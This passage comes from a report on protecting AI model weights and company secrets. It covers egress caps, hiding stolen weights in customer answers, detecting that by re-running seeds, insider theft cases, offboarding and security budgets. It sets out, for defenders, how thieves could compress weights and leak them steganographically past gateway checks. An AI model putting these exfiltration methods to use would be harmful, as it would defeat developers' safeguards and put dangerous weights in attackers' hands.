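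Ninety minutes at 1 gigabit a second is enough to remove the whole 4-bit copy. Three weeks at 1 megabit a second is enough for a 1-bit copy but for less than a quarter of the 8-bit one. A developer can turn the formula around to choose its cap:

highest safe rate = smallest useful copy in bits ÷ (time to detect + time to respond)

If the smallest useful copy is a trillion bits and the team can reliably detect and stop a transfer within a day, the cap should be below about 12 megabits a second. If detecting and stopping it takes three weeks, the cap should be below about 0.55 megabits a second. For a developer that can't lower the cap further, halving this response time gives the same protection as halving the cap.

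### How small a stolen copy can be

The compressed copies that companies run are usually a half or a quarter of the original size, because heavier compression makes a model slow or inaccurate. A thief can compress the model further and repair the damage afterwards with some extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* and claimed that thieves could shrink models 16 to 100 times with little loss.

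Their best evidence comes from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter, about 14 times smaller than the 16-bit original, and then trained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. Random weights given the same extra training scored 25.6 percent, about what guessing would give, so the compressed copy had kept nearly all the knowledge the test measures.

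A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, losing 5 points at about 3 bits per parameter and 22 points at about 1.5, though the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. They lacked the resources to test a 70-billion-parameter model, so they based their 160-fold figure for it on how closely the compressed weights match the originals. The measurements suggest that larger models may compress better, but nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model would still perform well after this kind of compression.

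RAND advises treating a model as a tenth of its real size, which is close to how far the small model could be compressed and still work. Basing the cap on the 8-bit size is probably too optimistic, and the 1-bit row of the table is safer.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make theft harder. Extra training to make the weights more difficult to compress raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 percent. Another measure was regularly scrambling the weights so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. The researchers found a way to line the pieces up again, but rebuilding the whole model that way remained hard. The cheapest measure was a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. Adding one took a tenth of a second and it survived further training, but they didn't test it against a thief who tries to remove it. A watermark can't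 stop a theft, but investigators could use it to identify the server the weights were stolen from.

### Traffic that has to leave

A network used only for research can run under a very tight cap on outgoing data, but servers that answer customers need a looser one because their answers have to go out. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe a one-terabyte model whose servers send out 1,000 gigabytes a day. (They write "Gb", which normally means gigabits, but their arithmetic works only for gigabytes.) That is an average of 93 megabits a second, and the cap has to be higher still to allow for busy hours. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy the model within a day.

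In practice the thief could use only part of it. If the gateway lets out nothing but answers to customers, the thief has to hide the data inside answers and collect it through customer accounts. Brown and colleagues modelled this for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits. They assumed that thieves control 200,000 of 100 million daily accounts and can hide data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. Their assumptions give the following times:

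| What an average account receives each day | Original weights | Weights compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of product matters more here than compression does. Adding one image a day cuts the time by a factor of about 50, while compression cuts it by a factor of 32. The number of accounts matters just as much, and 200,000 is a lot for a criminal group. A group with 2,000 accounts would need 100 times as long, or about a year for compressed weights with text and images.

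The researchers also assumed that the developer has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day. At that rate, thieves who need 188 days succeed 83 percent of the time. At 1 percent a day, they would succeed 15 percent of the time. Neither detection rate comes from data, and the model doesn't account for the likelihood that a busier thief is easier to spot.

A developer can lower this floor in several ways. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model's servers physically separate from those that produce images, voice and video. The cap then applies to the text that passes between them, and the bulky media never crosses the gateway that guards the main weights. The media models also have weights, but these are often less dangerous if stolen.

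Greenblatt adds that customers' prompts don't need to be sent back out, and that the model's intermediate reasoning and rejected drafts can usually stay inside. Researchers who use the model heavily can work on machines in the same data center. More ambitiously, he proposes running a weaker model on both sides of the gateway to predict what the stronger one will write, so that only corrections need to cross. He thought this might reduce the data sent to 0.1 bits per token but called himself "radically uncertain". At that rate, a trillion tokens would be 12.5 gigabytes, about a tenth the size of even a 1-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model. A popular model that wrote 100 trillion tokens would still send out 1.25 terabytes.

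The method therefore suits a developer's newest and most expensive model better than the cheap models that handle most requests. Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, estimated a 25 percent chance that such limits could cheaply force attackers to enter the building, and a 60 percent chance that they would be a useful line of defense.

### Checking answers for hidden data

The developer can also look for the hidden data itself. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers that a program generates from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the seed, it can run the same prompt again and should get the same answer. An answer that carries stolen data has to differ from it somewhere. Rinberg and colleagues turned this into a procedure:

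1. A gateway outside the model servers records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of the answers at random and checks them with a clean copy of the model.
3. It measures how plausible each token is, given the seed.
4. The security team investigates answers with too many implausible tokens.

Checking an answer costs less than generating it, because the model can process a finished text in one pass. But the check isn't exact, since chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the researchers' tests, this left the next token in doubt at about 2 percent of positions. A thief can hide data without standing out only in those positions.

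The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 real chat prompts. They calculated that hidden data could make up less than 0.5 percent of the largest model's traffic, so the one-day theft in their example would take more than 200 days. They report a false alarm rate below 1 percent in one place and of 0.01 percent in another, a difference that would greatly affect how many alarms a security team has to investigate.

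Their guarantee holds only if the thief doesn't control the checking server or its records and doesn't know which answers it will check. It also doesn't cover other routes, such as copying the weights from a developer's laptop or sending data out through the timing of answers.

Much work remains to turn a score for each token into a usable alarm. In a follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that between 41 and 87 percent of innocent answers, depending on the model, differed from the re-run in at least one token. When they set Rinberg and colleagues' method to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, it raised a false alarm in at least 98 percent of innocent runs of 250 answers. It also missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the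 scores, so this may not be the best way to use their method.

The new test considers how close the choice between the two most likely tokens was, and adds up the evidence from one answer to the next. It caught every simulated thief without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. It was less reliable against thieves who knew the seed, catching all of them on one model at 0.026 hidden bits per token but none on another at 0.030. Those runs lasted only 250 answers, enough to leak a few hundred bytes, so they don't show whether longer monitoring would catch a theft of the weights. The rate of false alarms stays low only while the model, its software and its customers' prompts resemble those used to set up the test, and all of these change often.

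In these experiments, the thief already controls the servers that run the model. Rinberg and colleagues present their work as a step from SL3 towards SL4, so a developer worried mainly about criminals should first get an ordinary cap on outgoing data and a destination list working on every network that holds weights.

### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in May 2025 and considered them more experimental than its other new controls. It expected the rates to become low enough "over time" that removing weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet. It didn't publish the rates. Anthropic said that setting limits helped it detect and respond to attacks, because doing so forced it to learn how data leaves its systems. It also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection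 to the outside.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 no longer uses the word "preliminary", but it claims only that the limits make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. The report also describes a rule in Anthropic's cloud accounts that blocks anyone from saving weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. The rule closes a gap in many egress limits, because a copy from one cloud account to another may never pass through the developer's gateway.

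Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on October 19, 2026, describes progress on the harder problem of live traffic. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether the answers it sends customers come from a particular set of weights. It also now signs all the tokens that pass between its internal systems to detect changes to them, and the signatures have caught one harmless glitch so far. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some model servers in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic doesn't say how much data a thief could still hide, and no outsider has published a test of these systems. Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, co-wrote two of the papers on checking answers, so the public research probably reflects the company's plans.

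### Signs that the limit is failing

Exceptions to the cap tend to accumulate. A team needs to move a dataset quickly, gets a faster route for a week, and nobody closes it. Ten forgotten routes of 100 megabits a second add up to 1 gigabit a second, which brings the removal time for the one-terabyte model back to 2.2 hours. The developer should track the combined capacity of all open exceptions, because a count doesn't show how large they are. Each exception should close automatically on a set date.

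Other copies may have no cap on outbound data. A backup system often has its own fast connection and permission to read everything. Partners' clouds also have their own outbound connections. In February 2026 Anthropic was offering its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service. In 2025 it listed nine controls that it said it required of partners. Egress limits weren't among them, though the list may be incomplete. A thief will look for the copy that can be taken out fastest, so the developer should calculate a removal time for every copy in its inventory and work on the shortest first.

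If the traffic monitor goes off every time a researcher moves a large file, the staff on duty will start closing alerts without reading them. A developer can check for this by counting how many alerts led to a conversation with the person responsible for the traffic. A better test is to send a harmless file of random data, as large as a compressed model, towards an outside address and time how long someone takes to stop it. The developer can then use that time in the formula for the cap.

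A cap can also be so high that it never affects anyone. Engineers who fear an outage may set it at ten times the busiest day's traffic, which protects little. A useful cap occasionally interferes with legitimate work, so someone senior has to defend it when it does.

### Code, keys and ideas

Everything above depends on the weights being large. Under a cap of 1 megabit a second, a one-terabyte model takes 93 days to copy out, but 100 megabytes of source code takes 13 minutes, and a 50-page description of a training method, saved as plain text, takes about a second.

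Checking answers for hidden data doesn't do much to protect small secrets either. At 0.03 hidden bits per token, a rate the newer test missed on one model, a thief could send out a 256-bit encryption key in about 30 ordinary answers, while a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter would take more than 130 trillion tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method can't stop small secrets from leaking.

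The list of approved destinations protects small files better than the cap does, because it can stop even a single page from going to an unknown address. But staff need email, shared documents and code hosting for their work, and a thief can send a file through any of these.

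## Limiting harm by ordinary insiders

Employees are better placed than any outside thief to take files, because they have logins and badges and know which files are valuable. The developer therefore has to limit what each employee can take and detect theft when it happens.

### Careless, angry and opportunistic staff

An ordinary insider is an employee or contractor who does harm with access they already have. Some are careless, such as an engineer who copies customer records to a personal account to finish a task at home. Others are angry with the company or see a chance to make money. The term excludes planted insiders, who take the job on someone else's behalf, and coerced insiders, who act under threat. Both are much harder to stop because they usually have an organization behind them that can supply money, equipment and instructions.

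Anthropic's split between "basic" and "sophisticated" insiders depends on whether someone can get access to the weights, not on their motives, which employers can rarely see. The labels can mislead, because a careless engineer who handles weights every day counts as sophisticated and an accountant who spends a year planning a theft counts as basic. The distinction is useful for deciding whose access to weights needs the strictest limits, but the controls below have to cover both groups because both can take code, research and customer data.

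Two criminal cases show how insiders get past such controls. Because both were detected, they don't show how many insiders go undetected or how many thefts the controls prevent.

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centers that train its AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Ding starts uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account |
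| June 2022 | A Chinese startup offers him the post of chief technology officer |
| May 2, 2023 | These uploads end, after more than 1,000 files |
| December 2, 2023 | He uploads more files, from China, to a second personal account |
| December 8 | Questioned by Google, he signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| December 26 | He resigns, with January 5 as his last day |
| December 29 | Google learns that he runs a company in China, suspends his access, searches his history and finds the earlier uploads |

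A jury convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing the trade secret convictions. On those counts, he looks like an ordinary insider who wanted to build his own business.

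The OpenAI case has not gone to trial. On September 30, 2026, the company found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. On October 9, the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an employee since July 2025. Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* calls him a software engineer, while Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* calls him an engineering lead. Prosecutors have charged him only with intercepting conversations, and he has pleaded not guilty.

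In October prosecutors left open whether the engineer wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both, according to The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. In November they told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had spied or acted for a foreign government. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that a judge then ordered his release on a $1 million bond and that his trial was due to begin on January 20.

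### Controls from hiring onward

Before hiring, a developer can confirm a candidate's identity, past jobs and references, and ask about outside business interests. These checks catch impostors and people with a record of theft, but they would probably have missed Ding and Alfozan. Ding's first upload came three years after he joined Google, and the alleged recordings began about 14 months after Alfozan joined OpenAI.

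Asking staff every year about outside work would help more. Google's contract barred staff from competing work, but Ding never disclosed his roles at two Chinese companies. A thief will probably lie, but a false answer gives the developer a clear reason to suspend access while it investigates. For the few people with the most sensitive access, security staff can also check company registers and conference programs. Google learned of Ding's company five weeks after he presented it to investors in Beijing.

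Nationality is a poor way to identify dishonest insiders. Both men came from abroad, but so do many engineers at AI companies, and nearly all of them are honest. Screening by nationality would also be illegal in many places and would drive away people the developer needs.

Narrow access limits what any one person can take. Google restricted the stolen trade secrets to staff whose duties related to them, including Ding. His defense argued that much of the material was open to a wide range of employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury still convicted him. Access based on a broad job description can easily include more than the work requires. Ding's work included software for GPUs, which Google buys from another company, but the files he took included designs for Google's own chips. Granting access project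 by project might have kept some of those designs from him.

Access to meeting rooms and calendars needs limits too. Alfozan was not authorized to use the conference room, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he searched an internal tool for meeting rooms, calendars and the places where executives met. A developer can put badge readers on such rooms and hide the details of executives' meetings from staff who don't attend them.

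Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. Examples include two-party authorization for access to weights and a rule that engineers can't release their own code without a colleague's review. The method does little to stop insiders from stealing documents they can already open without help, as Ding could. It also depends on colleagues taking their part seriously. While Ding was in China, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google office on three days, at his request, to make it look as though he was at work.

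Logs let a developer reconstruct what an insider did, provided the insider can't change them. Each record should go immediately to a separate store that the administrators of the monitored systems can't edit. Two years is a sensible minimum for keeping the records. When Google searched in December 2023, it found an insider's uploads dating back to May 2022. With only 12 months of logs, it would have missed the first seven months of uploads, and with 90 days it would have missed every upload to the first account.

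#### Personal accounts, USB devices and phones

A company can stop its laptops from writing to USB drives, and its network can block uploads to personal cloud accounts while allowing uploads to the company's own account with the same service. Google logged some transfers, including those to Google Drive and Dropbox. Ding copied text from the files into Apple's Notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. The US Department of Justice says this helped him avoid immediate detection, probably because the new files no longer carried the names or labels of the originals. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would have stopped these uploads regardless of the files' names or labels.

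Such rules cover only the company's own devices. Prosecutors say Alfozan's phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet and that he uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). A block on USB drives would not have caught the recorder either. Prosecutors allege that he modified it so that no data passed between it and the television, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

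Physical checks worked better. The conference room had no camera when someone installed the device, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), but a security sweep found the device about two days later, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. Sweeps have limits too. Prosecutors say they have dozens of recordings of OpenAI conversations from throughout September, so if their dates are right, some came from another device or an earlier installation. Sweeps also can't catch someone who records on a phone in their pocket, because that person leaves no device in the room.

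### Alarms on unusual downloads

Many companies use software that raises an alarm when someone downloads far more than usual or opens files unrelated to their work. Thieves are rare, so even a good alarm mostly flags honest people. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, five of whom steal something in a given year. The alarm catches 80 percent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

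true alarms = 5 × 0.80 = 4

false alarms = 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50

Of the 54 alarms, 4 (7 percent) are for actual thieves, and one of the five thieves goes undetected. If there were only one thief a year, fewer than 2 percent of alarms would be real. With five thieves, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to about 0.08 percent for half of the alarms to be real.

The 1 percent rate also needs a time period. A vendor may quote a rate per person per day, which sounds as good as a yearly rate but produces far more work. The table assumes that the alarm still catches four thieves a year and that an analyst needs two hours to investigate each alarm.

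| The alarm wrongly flags 1% of honest staff | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Analyst time a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year | 50 | 7% | 108 hours |
| Each month | 600 | 0.7% | 1,200 hours |
| Each working day | 12,500 | 0.03% | 25,000 hours, or about 12 full-time analysts |

The developer can improve these odds by monitoring fewer people. If four of the five thieves are among the 500 staff who can reach the most sensitive files, monitoring only those 500 produces about three true alarms and five false ones a year. This misses the fifth thief, so the developer has to rely on narrow access and the block on personal accounts to stop that person.

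An analyst can also often clear a large download without contacting anyone, by looking at the employee's current project. If this check clears 80 percent of the innocent cases and wrongly clears 10 percent of the thefts, about 14 of the original 54 alarms remain, and three or four of those are real thefts.

Once an analyst confirms an alarm, the security team needs to search much more deeply. Google noticed Ding's upload of December 2, 2023, and questioned him within six days. He said he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. Google found the files he had uploaded earlier only three weeks later, after it learned about his company. Investigators who mostly meet innocent people may get used to accepting reasonable explanations, much as approvers get used to clicking "yes". It would help to require the security team to search a person's whole transfer history before closing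 any case in which that person moved confidential files to a personal account.

### Removing access when someone leaves

Ding's signed statement did not get the files back. Prosecutors said that he downloaded the stolen material to his personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, which was after he had signed it. Cutting off his company account could not have prevented this, because the files were already in an account of his own. A developer therefore has to start before the last day:

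1. **On the day someone resigns**, the developer removes access to weights, unreleased research and customer data, except what the handover requires. The security team reviews the person's transfers as far back as the logs go. Ding's main uploads had stopped almost eight months before he resigned, so a review of his last 90 days would have found only the December files.
2. **On the last day**, at a set hour, the developer disables the central login and the badge, ends all open sessions and collects the devices. It also closes accounts at services outside the central login and replaces any shared keys that the person could read.
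3. **The next day**, a tester tries the old login, the badge and one of the old keys.

For a dismissal, the second step should happen while the manager is giving the news, because an angry person with a working login can do a lot of damage in an afternoon. Contractors need the same treatment, so their employers have to report departures the same day.

Waiting to fire a suspect may make sense when investigators want evidence. OpenAI found the recorder nine days before it fired Alfozan, and cameras reportedly recorded him looking behind the television during that time. Meanwhile, the developer can quietly remove the suspect's access to sensitive files and keep the person out of confidential meetings.

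Even a small failure rate in closing accounts matters because so many people leave. NCC Group's Chris Anley estimated staff turnover in the technology industry at 20 percent a year. At that rate, a company of 5,000 loses 1,000 people annually. If it forgets to close one account for 2 percent of them, it gains 20 abandoned accounts every year. Comparing the payroll list with every service's user list once a month would find most of them.

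### The cost to trust and open research

In the example above, the alarm flags about one honest employee in 100 each year, or one in 20 over five years. If each alarm leads to an interview with the security team, staff may stop reading anything outside their own projects. That would hurt an AI developer, because its researchers often get ideas from other teams' results and find mistakes in them.

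A developer can reduce the burden of monitoring on staff by focusing alarms on data that leaves the company and letting staff read ordinary research freely. It should tell staff what it monitors, apply the same rules to executives, and delete the record of an alarm once an analyst has cleared it. It should also check whether the alarms flag some nationalities or teams more than others.

Sharing documents in several versions is another compromise. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, regular staff received summaries of the company's reports on models' dangerous abilities and safeguards, with highly sensitive details removed. A smaller group saw nearly complete versions so they could point out safety problems.

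#### Staff who report safety concerns

Controls against insiders can also silence people who want to report a danger. In October 2026 OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers, who it said had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). That description could fit a careless leak, a sale of secrets or a disclosure of safety evidence to a regulator. Neither outsiders nor colleagues who are deciding whether to speak up can tell which it was from the description alone.

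Anthropic's 2025 policy promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying it out. The officer had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk. Anonymous reporting protects staff who report their own manager, but it helps less if the complaint is about the officer or the board. Download logs can also undo the anonymity, because the security team can guess who sent a report if only six people opened the document it describes.

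The developer should therefore forbid using security logs to identify someone who has made a report. Any exception should need approval from a person outside the reporter's management, such as an independent board member. The developer should also publish a list of regulators and other outside bodies that staff may contact, and state which documents staff may send. Those documents don't have to include the weights or the source code, because the evidence for a safety concern is usually a test result, an email or a few pages of a report.

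## What the controls cost in money, staff and speed

A developer that adopts these controls buys equipment and software licences and hires security staff. Other employees lose time to logins, access requests and blocked programs. Some work starts late or never happens because a researcher can't get access or a training run has to wait for a more secure cluster (a large group of linked computers). A security budget includes the purchases and the security team's pay but leaves out the lost time and the delayed or abandoned work, which may cost the developer more.

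### What other companies spend

IANS, a cybersecurity research firm, and the recruiter Artico Search survey security chiefs every year. IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) draws on self-reported figures from 587 of them. On average, security took 10.9 percent of IT spending and 0.69 percent of revenue. Pay for security staff made up 39 percent of the security budget, software 29 percent and outsourcing 12 percent.

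Security's share of IT spending is lower in other surveys. Avasant's *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget* (2025) estimates around 7 percent, up from about 2 percent a decade earlier. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* gives 5.8 percent for retail and hospitality firms, from a survey of more than 200 security chiefs. Those firms spent 0.75 percent of revenue on security and 3.9 percent on IT, but 5.8 percent of that IT spending would be only 0.23 percent of revenue. Averages of ratios don't have to multiply exactly, but a threefold gap suggests that firms counted different things as IT or as security.

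In the 2026 IANS survey of 500 executives, security spending rose 5 percent (Jones 2026, *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*). But 55 percent of firms kept their budgets flat or cut them (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*), so a minority with large increases must have pulled the average up. Software grew to 35 percent of the budget, two points behind staff pay. Budgets ranged from about $1 million a year at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at companies with revenue above $10 billion. That is about 1 percent of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue and 0.3 percent for one with $10 billion.

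Share of IT spending is a poor guide to how much an AI developer should spend on security. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If all of that counted as IT, the IANS average would imply almost $2 billion of security spending a year. But most of the money pays for processors to train and run models, which don't need security staff in proportion to their price. Share of revenue is a better guide, though it changes quickly at a company whose revenue grows as fast as Anthropic's.

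Security teams are often held back by a lack of staff rather than money. Only 11 percent of the chiefs in the 2025 survey said they had enough staff, and even among those with teams of 100 or more, only 22 percent did. They said shortages had delayed or cancelled security projects. Steve Martano of Artico Search told IANS that companies often pay for tools but not for the people to run them, so the tools go partly unused.

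### Security staff at AI developers

Anthropic expected its ASL-3 standard to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees. In May 2025 it reported 5.2 percent, which it counted as meeting the commitment. That figure includes "security-adjacent" roles, so a stricter count might have fallen below 5 percent. Anthropic had put more than 100 new controls in place for the standard.

Anthropic has since moved more people to this work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes two waves in 2026. Dozens of technical employees moved first, mostly from the teams that train models and run them for customers. In November Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. These moves can't be used to update the 5.2 percent, because the new jobs include alignment work (making models behave as intended) as well as security. Hiring a security engineer from outside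 adds a salary, but moving a senior researcher also means losing the research that person would have done, which a staffing ratio doesn't measure.

### A budget for 5,000 employees

Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees and 1,000 contractors. Applying Anthropic's ratio of 5.2 percent to the employees gives a starting estimate of 260 security staff. The budget assumes that each of them costs $400,000 a year, including benefits and shares. The *2026 CISO Salary Report* (Townsend, 2026) puts the median total pay of US security chiefs at $397,000. Security engineers earn less than their chiefs at most companies, so the assumption is probably too high for a typical firm but reasonable for a leading AI developer that competes for scarce security staff.

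Software costs are harder to estimate. In the 2026 survey, companies spent about 95 cents on security software for every dollar of security pay. Applying that ratio to this team's pay would give $98 million, but vendors don't charge more because a customer pays high salaries. If the developer pays twice the usual salaries, the software bill for a team of this size is closer to $49 million. The same adjustment, using the 2025 split, gives about $16 million for outsourced work such as monitoring and testing.

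| Item | Calculation | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security keys | 5,000 people × 2 keys × $50 (assumed price) | $0.5 million |
| Laptops for contractors | 1,000 × $2,000 (assumed price) | $2 million |
| Security staff | 260 × $400,000 | $104 million |
| Security software | 35/37 of staff pay, halved | $49 million |
| Outsourced work | 12/39 of staff pay, halved | $16 million |
| Everyone's lost time | 5 minutes a day each, equal to 52 full-time people | $21 million |
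| **Total** | | **About $192 million** |

Excluding the cost of lost time, the developer spends about $34,000 per employee. Any company this size would pay for some of this anyway, so the extra cost of reaching the standard is smaller than the total.

Five minutes a day across 5,000 people is about 417 hours, which is where the 52 full-time people come from. The five minutes are an assumption too, but the interruptions described in earlier sections could plausibly add up to them:

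| Interruption | How often | Minutes per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in with a key and PIN | Once a day, 20 seconds | 0.3 |
| Touching the key again before sensitive actions | Four times a day, 10 seconds each | 0.7 |
| Requesting access, or approving a colleague's request | Once a week, 10 minutes | 2 |
| Getting a blocked program, app or vendor approved | Once a month, 40 minutes | 2 |

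Logging in accounts for about 7 percent of the lost time here, and requests account for 80 percent. Hiring ten people to answer requests would cost the developer $4 million and, if it halved the time requests take, would save about $8 million of other people's time.

The company-wide average also doesn't show who loses the time. If the 50 people who work directly with the weights each lost an hour a day, that would equal only about six full-time jobs. But the next model may depend on their work, and a developer that tracks only the average won't notice their lost time.

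There is little direct evidence of how much these controls slow engineers. Anthropic said in 2025 that extra code reviews, signed code changes and named owners for critical code had not significantly reduced engineering speed. It published no measurement, and the claim didn't cover two-party authorization or limits on outgoing data. Anthropic also used Claude to help review routine changes, which probably saved reviewers some time.

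A developer can measure how much a control slows its own staff. It can introduce the control to a randomly chosen half of its teams, and to the rest a month or two later, then compare how long similar tasks take. It should also log how long people wait on each access request and how many give up, because an abandoned request leaves no other trace.

### Which assumption matters most

| Changed assumption | Added to the $192 million |
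|---|---|
| A key costs $100 instead of $50 | $0.5 million |
| People lose 15 minutes a day instead of 5 | $42 million |
| Each employee costs $600,000 a year instead of $400,000 | $62 million |
| Security staff make up 10 percent of employees instead of 5.2 | $96 million, before any extra software |
| A new model comes out six weeks late, and the developer loses 5 percent of its revenue during those weeks | $388 million |

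Security keys cost too little to be a good reason to put off phishing-resistant login. The ordinary costs depend mostly on the size of the security team, but delaying a major model can outweigh all of them.

The last row uses Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An S-1 is the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The 5 percent loss is a guess, but losing only 2.5 percent of revenue over six weeks would cost as much as the whole budget for a year. The true loss could be close to zero if customers keep using the old model until the new one arrives, or much larger if they switch to a rival's model in the meantime.

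### What fast growth adds

A company that doubles its staff in a year has to repeat much of the work. If the developer grows from 5,000 to 10,000 employees while a fifth of its staff leave each year, it hires about 6,500 people. Their security keys cost only $650,000, but the security team has to hire about 340 people that year, or six to seven a week, to stay at 5.2 percent of staff.

The average security team in the 2025 IANS survey grew by 7 percent. If this developer's team grew at that rate, it would fall from 5.2 to 2.8 percent of employees because total headcount would grow faster. The developer may therefore want to move engineers over from research, as Anthropic did, because they already know the company's systems and need no background check.

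*New clusters.* Anthropic spent almost four times as much on computing in the first half of 2026 as it had a year earlier, and the New York Times counts agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of them conditional. If engineers set up the outgoing-data cap, storage rules and access list by hand for each cluster, that work grows with the number of clusters. A developer that writes these settings once, in the code that builds every new cluster, pays more at the start and much less afterwards. It also avoids clusters set up in a hurry without the cap.

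As a company grows, its sales, personnel and IT teams need software from more vendors. In 2026, testers from the startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal network as part of Anthropic's bug bounty. They reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems and exposed staff salaries and Slack messages, according to TRT Haber. Security researchers blamed careless handling of third-party software. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before the testers reported it, and that it closed their access the same day.

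Anthropic is replacing some outside software with its own, which Claude helps write. This removes suppliers, but Anthropic's engineers have to maintain and secure the new code for years, and licence budgets don't include that work.

Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If each took two hours on average to check and fix, the work would have taken 36,000 hours, or about 18 people for a year. At $400,000 per person, that would be about $7 million. Many of the issues were probably minor, and a few may have taken weeks.

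*Exceptions for launches.* When a launch date is close, the easiest way past a control is a temporary exemption. If the developer grants about the same number for each launch:

exceptions open just after a launch = new exceptions per launch ÷ share closed before the next launch

If each launch adds 20 exceptions and the team closes 80 percent of all open exceptions before the next launch, the number open peaks at 25. If launches come faster and the team closes only 40 percent between them, the peak rises to 50, even though nobody has become more careless. In 2025 Anthropic planned to improve its metrics for closing exceptions on time. A developer could also cap each product team's open exceptions, so that a team at its limit has to close one before it gets another.

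### Revenue, computing and the price of a breach

For a developer with Anthropic's income, the budget is small. It comes to about 0.3 percent of revenue at the third-quarter rate and 1 percent of computing costs at the rate of the first half of 2026. Anthropic appears to have money to spare, although *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year. Most of that loss was an accounting charge that followed from the company's rising valuation, and its operating loss was $693 million. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that its share sale in November raised another $81 billion.

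A small developer with 500 employees and $100 million in revenue would spend about $19 million on the same standard, or 19 percent of its revenue. In the IANS survey, companies of that size usually budget about $1 million for security, which pays for one security engineer at $400,000 and some software. Such a company should begin with controls that take hours of work instead of paid licences, such as deleting unused access keys, stopping staff from connecting apps themselves and pinning software versions. Two security keys for every employee would cost $50,000.

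If the full set of controls cut the yearly chance of a serious breach from 30 to 10 percent, a breach would have to cost at least $960 million ($192 million ÷ 0.2) for the controls to break even on money alone. The thefts from Snowflake's customers cost the victim companies far less than that, at more than $9.5 million in total.

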